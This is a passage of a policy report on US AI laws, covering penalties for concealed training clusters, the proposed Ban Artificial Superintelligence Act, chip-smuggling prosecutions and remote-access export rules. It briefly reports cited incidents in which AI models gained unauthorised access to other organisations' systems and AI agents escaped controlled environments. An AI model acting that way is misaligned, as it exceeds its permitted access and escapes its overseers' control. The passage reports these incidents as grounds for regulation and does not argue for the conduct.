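Employees are the most likely source of information about a model that its developer never releases. California's SB 53 specifically protects employees who report violations only if they are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A purchasing manager who ordered the chips, or a technician who installed them, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

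### No offence of running an unreported cluster

None of the four statutes makes it an offence to run a cluster without telling the authorities. A company that owns 100,000 H100s doesn't have to file anything until it develops a covered model. If it rents the chips to a customer that develops one, only the customer has to file.

The statutes' own penalties are civil or administrative, so nobody goes to prison for breaching these duties alone. A knowingly false disclosure statement could lead to a prosecution under New York's general law against filing false documents, but that law wouldn't cover a company that hides completely, because it never files a statement.

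CNA finds that AI developers have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, let alone to report their hardware. It lists other legal routes, including the rule that public companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents, the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive practices, and ordinary fraud law. These apply when a company has misled investors or consumers, or when something has already gone wrong, so they may not cover a private company that quietly runs a large cluster.

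### Are civil fines enough?

Civil fines are easier to impose than criminal penalties. New York can impose its daily fine after notice and a hearing, without first going to court. An Attorney General who sues over a missing framework has to meet only the lower civil standard of proof and, under the state statutes, does not have to prove intent. A criminal case over the same document could take years and fail because one manager plausibly claimed not to have known about the law.

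Modest fines also encourage companies to correct their mistakes. A developer that discovers it left synthetic data out of its compute total can file late and stop the daily fine. If its managers faced prison, they would consult defence lawyers first and disclose as little as possible. Regulators are still working out how to count compute and need engineers to speak to them frankly. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and for such companies a small fine with bad publicity is probably enough.

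But those companies are not the most likely to hide a cluster. The maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a company "large". At $1 per chip-hour, New York's daily fine equals a day's rent on about 42 H100s. The EU's percentage-based fine is far more serious for a big company, but a start-up with no turnover faces at most €15 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of renting the chips for our hypothetical model. The company pays the fine in every case, so the manager who ordered the concealment may lose nothing. The chance of escaping detection weakens the deterrent further.

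Civil fines work well for late, careless or incomplete filings by companies the authorities already know. For deliberate concealment, they are too small and fall on the wrong party. New York's original $30 million fine would have been larger, but still less than a quarter of the rental cost.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reported in July 2026 that the federal government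 had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The firm thinks the Illinois law may be more open to challenge because it requires annual audits.

The more serious threat to the state laws comes from Congress. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would pre-empt state laws on how developers build models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

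The draft has since been split into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the bills could be combined for a vote in December.

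California's SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. The timing of the draft federal bill matters more for New York and Illinois, because their registration duties begin on 1 January 2027 and concern what a developer does before release, which the bill would bar states from regulating. If Congress passed the bill in December without an equivalent duty, no American statute would require a company to identify itself before starting a secret training run.

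## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and other US bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose far heavier penalties than any state law contains. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. An individual who violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its assets and its right to operate.

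### What the bill would ban

The bill would permanently ban "superintelligence", which usually means a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. It would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Under those rules, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or shut down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

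The pause is the part most relevant to hidden training runs. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover a model kept for research, and the state laws penalize companies for failing to file paperwork. A ban on development applies from the first day of training, even if the developer never releases the model. The hypothetical company that secretly trained a model with 2×10^26 operations would have broken this law by training it, and a prosecutor would not need to identify a missed filing.

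The number of training runs the pause would stop depends on what counts as "advanced." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives no numerical threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, as in the EU, it would be a tenth of the one in the three state laws. A numerical threshold would also let people who could face prison check their training plans against it before they start.

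The ban on superintelligence itself depends on what a system can do. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that some chatbots already on sale match humans at a broad range of tasks. It would be harder to show that they exceed humans in most domains, as the press release's wording requires. Both descriptions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

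The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so unless the capacity to deceive is defined narrowly, the ban would cover most of the industry.

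### Prison for recklessness

Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law". The state laws, by contrast, fine only the company. If the prison terms cover only those two groups, an engineer who built a hidden cluster on a manager's instructions would fall into neither, and could testify against the manager with less fear of prosecution.

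Recklessness is much easier to prove than the wilfulness that section 705 of the Defense Production Act requires. Suppose the pause starts at 10^25 operations and a company plans a run of 9×10^24. Its engineers warn that the run has a one-in-three chance of exceeding the threshold, and a manager approves it without asking for a better estimate. The approval would probably be reckless. Recklessness normally concerns the facts and not the law, so ignorance of the pause would not be a defence.

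The standard works less well for capabilities. Every developer of a frontier model knowingly takes some risk that the model will have a banned ability. A jury would have to decide whether that risk was substantial and unjustified, and experts would disagree. The lower mental element seems fair for a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate how much compute it uses, but harsh for a list of abilities that developers often discover only after training.

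According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the bans. The government could therefore act against a concealed cluster before training begins. However, criminal attempts generally require intent, so recklessness would probably not be enough.

"Circumvent" could cover a company that splits one run of 1.2×10^25 operations in half to stay below a threshold of 10^25. It could also cover a company that openly stops at 9×10^24, which is lawful avoidance under an ordinary reporting rule. Congress could exclude the second case by limiting the word to deliberate evasion.

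### Dissolving the company and taking its chips

The sponsors say companies would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes a milder penalty, in which a company would lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets associated with a violation.

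States charter most American companies, so a federal agency could not simply cancel a charter. Federal courts have some experience with dissolution, however, because racketeering law already lets them order it for an enterprise. For a large developer with other businesses, dissolution would be worse than any fine in the state laws. But someone who hides a cluster may well put it in the name of a company created for that purpose, and dissolving that company would do its owners almost no harm. Revoking authorisation would also have no effect on a company that never applied for it.

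Forfeiture is a better penalty for concealment because the cluster itself is the most valuable property involved. The 101,000 H100s that would reach the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed threshold cost about $2.5 billion. If the government also took the trained model, the company would lose both the hardware and the product of its secret run.

### People who house or supply a cluster

Tom's Guide lists the prohibited acts as developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems. If a developer secretly trained a banned model in a converted warehouse, the company that owned the building and supplied the electricity would have done none of these, and neither would the company that sold the developer its servers.

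A prosecutor could call it circumvention if the landlord put the electricity account in a false name to keep officials from noticing the tenant, but no prohibition clearly applies if the landlord only collected the rent. The phrase "unaffiliated individuals" describes who can go to prison for a violation and does not make it a violation for a landlord to house a cluster.

The prosecutor would otherwise need the general federal law on aiding and abetting, which punishes a helper as if they were the main offender. The helper must know about the crime and intend to help it succeed. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it, but ordinary suspicion is not enough. A reckless landlord would therefore probably go free, even though the developer could go to prison for being equally reckless. The same applies to a compute provider that rents out the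 chips, even though it owns the machines used for training.

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), an earlier bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley, explicitly covers helpers. It would ban trade in AI technology with China and punish anyone who wilfully breaks the ban, attempts or conspires to do so, or "aids and abets" a violation. Naming helpers would warn suppliers, but it adds little to the general law. To cover careless landlords and dealers, a bill would need to give them a duty of their own, such as reporting the site or checking the customer.

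The landlord might worry more about forfeiture than prison. In civil forfeiture, the government can take property used in a crime without convicting its owner. Federal law generally protects owners who did not know about the crime, or who did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. If the warehouse counts as an asset associated with the violation, a landlord who discovered the cluster and kept quiet could lose the building.

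### Four other bills

The other bills rely more on disclosure, fines and inspections:

| Bill | What it applies to | Main penalties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and "advanced" AI | Up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture, loss of authorisation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
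| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building or upgrading AI data centres, including dense sites above 20 megawatts | Halt to construction, published data on each site, inspection, subpoena |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies that train frontier models | Published information, incident reports, independent verification |
| H.R. 9183 | AI sites above 50 megawatts | Annual reports |

The Risk Evaluation Act would create a federal programme to test advanced models and bar anyone from deploying one without complying. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation, a thousand times New York's daily fine for failing to register. At $1 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 H100s costs $240,000 a day, so the minimum fine is about four times the rent. Renting 101,000 costs about $2.4 million a day, more than twice the minimum fine.

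The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations" in its definition of an advanced system, so a developer could not get a training run under the threshold by using integer arithmetic. But the fine applies to deployment, so a developer that kept its model for its own staff would probably not have to pay it. The bill would also have the government plan for monitoring hardware and cloud computing. That monitoring could eventually reveal such a developer, but the plan itself would not require developers to report.

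The FRONTIER Act is similarly weak against concealment. Independent verifiers can expose false statements by a participating company, but they can't visit a company that nobody knows is training frontier models.

### Megawatts and operations

The Data Center Moratorium Act and H.R. 9183 set their thresholds in megawatts, which measure how much electricity a site can use at any moment. This is closer to a measure of a cluster's capacity than of a model's training compute, which is the total number of operations performed during training.

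An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. Its share of the server, networking and cooling brings this to roughly 1,400 watts, so a megawatt supports about 700 chips. If the chips again run at 40% of their peak speed, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Power | H100s | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 megawatts | 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 20 megawatts | 14,300 | 20 days | 200 days |
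| 50 megawatts | 35,700 | 8 days | 81 days |
| 141 megawatts | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The last row is the cluster that BIS would have made reportable in 2024 on the 16-bit reading of its rule. Both bills set much lower thresholds, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s would still fall below both.

A reporting threshold set in megawatts, like a duty to report clusters, lets a prosecutor prove a failure to report without the company's own logs. A site's power capacity appears in its grid connection agreement, building permits and transformer specifications. The owner ordered that equipment and can hardly claim not to have known its size, so an honest mistake is less likely and a severe penalty for not reporting is easier to justify.

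The duty can also fall on whoever runs the site, which partly addresses the problem with landlords. A warehouse owner would have to report a 50-megawatt AI site even without knowing what the tenant was training there.

The main disadvantage of a megawatt rule is that conventional data centres and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of electricity, so the rule needs a second test to pick out AI. The text of the Moratorium Act from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders covers a facility if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it exceeds 20 megawatts and meets a technical test. A facility passes the technical test if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, or if it cools its hardware by piping liquid to individual components or submerging the hardware in liquid.

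Two fully loaded eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, so AI sites would often meet the technical test. The test is practical to enforce because it covers what a site is "designed or equipped" to deliver, so an inspector can check cables and pipes while the machines are switched off. The phrase "at scale" is a poor basis for a criminal charge because the owner of a smaller site cannot tell from it whether the law applies.

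A fixed megawatt threshold also weakens as chips improve. If a new chip does twice as many operations per watt, a site just below 20 megawatts can train twice as large a model in the same time. Better chips don't weaken a threshold set in operations, though more efficient algorithms weaken both kinds. Several sites below the threshold can work on one model, so the law would need to add up the power of sites under common control.

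Annual reports, as in H.R. 9183, are too slow for this purpose. A 50-megawatt site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 81 days, more than nine months before its next report. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would act earlier by stopping construction until Congress passes laws that include federal review of AI products before release. But it targets building and upgrading, so a cluster finished before it took effect could keep running.

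### The sponsors' case for prison

Sanders and Casar argue that AI could kill huge numbers of people and that its developers are losing control of it. MeriTalk reports that Sanders' office cites incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. His office also says that AI companies have said they would pause if their technology became too dangerous, but have taken no meaningful steps to do so. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

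These arguments support binding rules, but prison needs a further justification. Fines in existing laws are low enough for a company to pay easily, but it cannot serve a manager's prison sentence. The government also cannot rely on suing the company afterwards if the harm could be irreversible.

The bill has some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". In the quoted statements, they back a ban on superintelligence or warn of its risks, but neither discusses the 20-year sentences.

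The sponsors describe 20 years as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is true of one federal offence, which punishes wilfully taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, or knowingly giving it material support, with up to 20 years. But under the Atomic Energy Act, knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon carries 25 years to life. The AI bill therefore sets a lighter sentence than the closest nuclear offence, though it also covers reckless conduct.

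That second difference weakens the comparison. People who build an atomic bomb know what they are building, but a developer may not know that a model has crossed into superintelligence until someone tests it. Hiding a cluster from the authorities resembles the nuclear offences more closely, because it is always deliberate. The law on terrorist weapons programmes is also a model for rules on suppliers, because it punishes people who knowingly provide support even if they build nothing.

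### Competitiveness, vagueness and overreach

President Trump is the bill's most powerful opponent. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him saying his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

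They have a point, because American prison terms mainly deter people whom American courts can reach. A pause would bind companies in California while a Chinese competitor kept training, and some developers might move abroad. The sponsors want to address this with international agreements and export controls, which could slow foreign developers but would not stop those who already have enough chips.

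This objection is much weaker against a penalty for concealment, because reporting a cluster does not delay training on it. Someone who wants America to win the AI race could still support prison for an executive who hides 100,000 chips from the government, especially if a foreign rival might be using them.

Vagueness is a more serious problem for the bill. The Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair warning, but the bill's capability bans don't make clear which systems developers could go to prison for building. A compute or power threshold would be much clearer, though it would also cover some harmless projects.

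Critics who call the bill overreaching object to its combination of penalties. The same maximum sentence would apply to a manager who carelessly let a run exceed the threshold and to one who spent years hiding a superintelligence project. Judges could give the first manager a much shorter sentence, but the threat of 20 years would still discourage people from admitting mistakes. Some campaigners who share the sponsors' fears also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Separate offences for careless and deliberate breaches would address much of this criticism.

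### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by early October 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was in committee. The Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, had not reached a floor debate by June 2026. The Data Center Moratorium Act dates from March 2026. The FRONTIER Act had the clearest route to a vote, possibly in December.

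The Los Angeles Times considers Sanders and Casar's bill unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its supporters must introduce it again in the new Congress. Sanders and Casar want their bill to be a top priority if Democrats win both chambers in the November elections. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, even a Democratic majority would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

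Rules milder than a ban have broader support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. A duty to report large clusters, with prison only for deliberate concealment, would be a much smaller step for those members than a ban on superintelligence.

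## The prosecution over dummy AI servers

People who smuggle AI chips to China already face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose for building banned AI. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers. Diverting controlled goods means sending them to a buyer or country other than the one declared.

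The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims below about their conduct are allegations that no jury has heard.

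### A buyer in Southeast Asia

Liaw and Chang allegedly used a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", as an intermediary, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allegedly told its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records to persuade Super Micro that the servers would stay with Company-1.

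The Justice Department did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro identified itself the same day, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). In a separate case, the department alleges that three other people listed Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, and they give no figure for any other period.

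Prices from another smuggling case allow a rough estimate of the number of chips. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. With eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s. Networked into one cluster and running at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 H100s, which would exceed BIS's proposed reporting threshold if their speed is measured in 8-bit operations, but not if it is measured in 16-bit operations. The actual servers also included the newer B200, so the chips were probably fewer and faster than this estimate assumes.

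### The warehouse inspection

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

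The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to store the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. In December the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for this visit, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

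The Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer was deceived. Checking serial numbers against a list is a weak test if someone can move the stickers. A non-working replica would fail any test that required it to perform a calculation.

Using dummy servers to disguise the absence of real machines is different from hiding a cluster that exists. The Commerce officer had an address to visit and a record of what should have been there, but an official looking for a concealed cluster would have neither. A company could still use dummy servers to evade a domestic reporting law, as with the export rules, if it declared its chips at one site and then secretly moved them to another.

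### Which charges cover the shipping and which cover the lies

In March, prosecutors charged all three men with three conspiracies. Sun's guilty plea added a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. A conspiracy charge punishes an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors do not have to trace every server to China.

| Conspiracy to... | Maximum prison term | Main conduct it covers | Does it depend on an export? |
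|---|---|---|---|
| Violate the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years | Sending servers to China without a licence | Yes |
| Smuggle goods from the United States | 5 years | Sending goods abroad illegally | Yes |
| Defraud the United States | 5 years | Deceiving officials who enforce export controls | No, but officials must be carrying out a lawful function |
| Obstruct justice | Depends on the statute used | Interfering with an official proceeding or investigation | No, but there must be something to obstruct |

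The Supreme Court held in 1924 that defrauding the United States includes using deceit to obstruct a lawful government function, even if no money is taken. Staging a warehouse for a Commerce inspector fits that definition well. The inspection is also a plausible basis for the obstruction charge, although that charge could concern the later criminal investigation instead. Obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency carries up to five years in prison, while falsifying records to impede a federal investigation carries up to 20.

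The offenses of illegal shipping and lying partly overlap, because the Export Control Reform Act also forbids false statements to Commerce in an investigation under the export rules. Prosecutors can therefore treat the deception as part of the conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In another case, described below, they brought a charge with the same maximum against a man accused of telling inspectors to keep quiet about where chips were going. But the Act punishes these lies because they concern exports. Outside export control, lying to a federal official usually carries up to five years.

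The Act's criminal penalties, like those of the Defense Production Act, require proof of wilfulness. Elaborate deception makes wilfulness much easier to prove, because people who believe their shipments are legal have little reason to build thousands of fake servers.

### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Sun first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027 and notes that the details of any cooperation are undisclosed. That date would leave time for him to testify at Liaw's trial, but it does not show that he has agreed to. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against the other two men.

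Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is free on a $5 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 2 November 2026 before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, remains a fugitive, so the 20-year maximum has little immediate effect on him.

Prosecutors have so far charged only individuals, not Super Micro, although federal law allows them to charge a company for crimes that employees commit partly for its benefit. The state AI laws, by contrast, fine only companies. Super Micro's chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company too, and in August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

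### Maximum sentences and actual ones

On 12 June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to illegally export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). If the conviction was under the Export Control Reform Act, the sentence was about a twentieth of the maximum. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so the extra day makes the defendant eligible. With full credit, the defendant would serve about ten months.

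That sentence is one day longer than the maximum for wilfully withholding a report under the Defense Production Act. But one case is a poor guide to what Liaw or Sun might receive, because judges consider the value of the goods, the defendant's role and any help given to investigators. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would weigh heavily against anyone convicted of organising the scheme.

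Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Houston, produced the first convictions for diverting AI chips, according to prosecutors. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to Townhall's *Houston Firm Owner Pleads Guilty as U.S. Seizes $50M* (2025). A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026, but no sentence had been widely reported by early October.

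Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million in chips from a North Carolina supplier and paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, so agents stopped roughly two-thirds of the total. Across the whole operation, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash.

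Prosecutors charged two other men in related schemes. Benlin Yuan, who allegedly helped recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal the destination, faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Fanyue Gong, accused of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, faced up to 10 years in prison. Both were in custody when the Justice Department (2025) announced the operation.

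A $1 million fine is trivial compared with these sums, so seizure probably hurts a smuggling business more. Export law also allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. For the $510 million in servers that allegedly reached China in spring 2025, the maximum would be just over $1 billion. None of the state AI laws ties its fine to the value of the hardware.

### Why hiding a cluster at home is different

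In October 2026, the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology company, whom the Los Angeles Times identifies as Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer. He allegedly told manufacturers that servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then sent them on to China. The newspaper could not reach him for comment. Exporting this type of hardware to China requires a licence, but exporting it to Malaysia or Singapore does not. Someone who knowingly forwards a legally exported server from either country to China without a licence could therefore face a charge carrying up to 20 years in prison.

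A company that buys 10,000 H100s and installs them in Texas can keep the cluster secret and train models on it without violating the Export Control Reform Act or smuggling law, because it has exported nothing. If its managers had secretly sent the same chips to China, they could each face 20 years in prison.

The charges that cover deception could apply inside the United States, but only if the deception were aimed at an official. If BIS learned of the Texas cluster and the managers staged an empty warehouse to mislead its inspector, prosecutors could charge a conspiracy to defraud the United States, and possibly false statements or obstruction, even if nothing had been exported. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect premises. But the company has no standing federal duty to report the cluster, so staying silent would not amount to any of the four conspiracies.

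Exports can reasonably be punished more severely, because American officials can still seize chips in Texas or question their owner but lose most of that power once the chips are in China. This supports a lower maximum sentence for hiding a cluster at home, but it does not explain why hiding one should be no offence at all.

Some of the evidence in the smuggling cases also exists only because of export law. Hsu acknowledged in writing that regulated products could not be exported without a government license, which would have made it hard for him to claim ignorance at trial. A buyer who plans to use the chips in the United States signs nothing comparable about reporting a cluster. If chip sellers had to notify large buyers of a reporting duty and obtain a signature, prosecutors would have similar evidence that the buyer knew of the duty.

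Singapore has used an offence less closely tied to the border. PC Gamer's *Singapore case of fraudulent AI chip shipments to China* reports that it charged three men with making false representations to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Such an offence could cover someone who lied to a supplier to build a concealed cluster within the country, but it would not cover a buyer who told the supplier the truth and hid the cluster only from the government.

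### How the schemes came to light

The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip. American prosecutors have not publicly explained what first led them to the Super Micro defendants, and the evidence they rely on may have emerged only after they had a suspect. The warehouse camera footage, for example, is powerful evidence against Sun, but someone had to know which warehouse to check.

ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent chips to firms in Malaysia and Singapore that never paid for them, and instead received money from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company. TRT World's *US arrest two Chinese nationals over AI chip exports* reports that the shipments continued for about three years. Hsu's company had been inactive for a decade before it began buying chips, and received more than $50 million in transfers linked to China, according to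 KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). In Lui's case, prosecutors cite an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China.

Agents also intercepted 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta in February 2025. That May, an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

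Much of this would not help to find a concealed domestic cluster. The chips would never cross a border, so there would be no export declaration to check and no shipment for customs to stop. An American company paying an American supplier from its own bank account would look normal. Tips could still work, because installing thousands of chips takes many people. Investigators could also ask where the company had room for so many servers, which is what the false leases were allegedly meant to explain in Company-1's case. An authority that knew about a large purchase could ask which site supplies the power.

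Investigators eventually found the people involved in all these cases, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such schemes succeed. The Super Micro conspiracy allegedly began around October 2023 and lasted more than two years before prosecutors charged anyone. Together, the Super Micro, Gatekeeper and Earthmade cases involve about $3 billion in hardware, which could be most of the AI hardware smuggled from the United States or a small fraction of it. The growing number of prosecutions could reflect more smuggling, better enforcement or both.

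The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Smugglers who wrote incriminating emails or worked in front of cameras were easier to prosecute than careful ones, and very large orders attract more attention. To estimate how much hardware is missing, officials would need to compare the number of chips sold with the number they can locate. American authorities can obtain sales records from suppliers, but without a reporting duty they have no complete list of where the chips are.

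## The US rule on renting AI chips remotely

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could rent them in a data centre outside China instead of smuggling them in. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The customer can download the finished model, so the chips never need to enter China. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, restricted this practice with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

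### How the gap arose

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for selling advanced chips in third countries "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the restriction by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied worldwide, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

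The 2023 text did not mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that supplied computing power to China. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Such deals appeared to be legal at the time.

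BIS addressed remote rentals of AI chips in May 2025, but only with a warning. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a policy statement in which BIS told suppliers to look for "red flags", meaning signs of a possible violation. One red flag was a cloud company seeking chips to train models for Chinese firms, because those models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese customer apparently still needed no licence.

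### What now needs a licence

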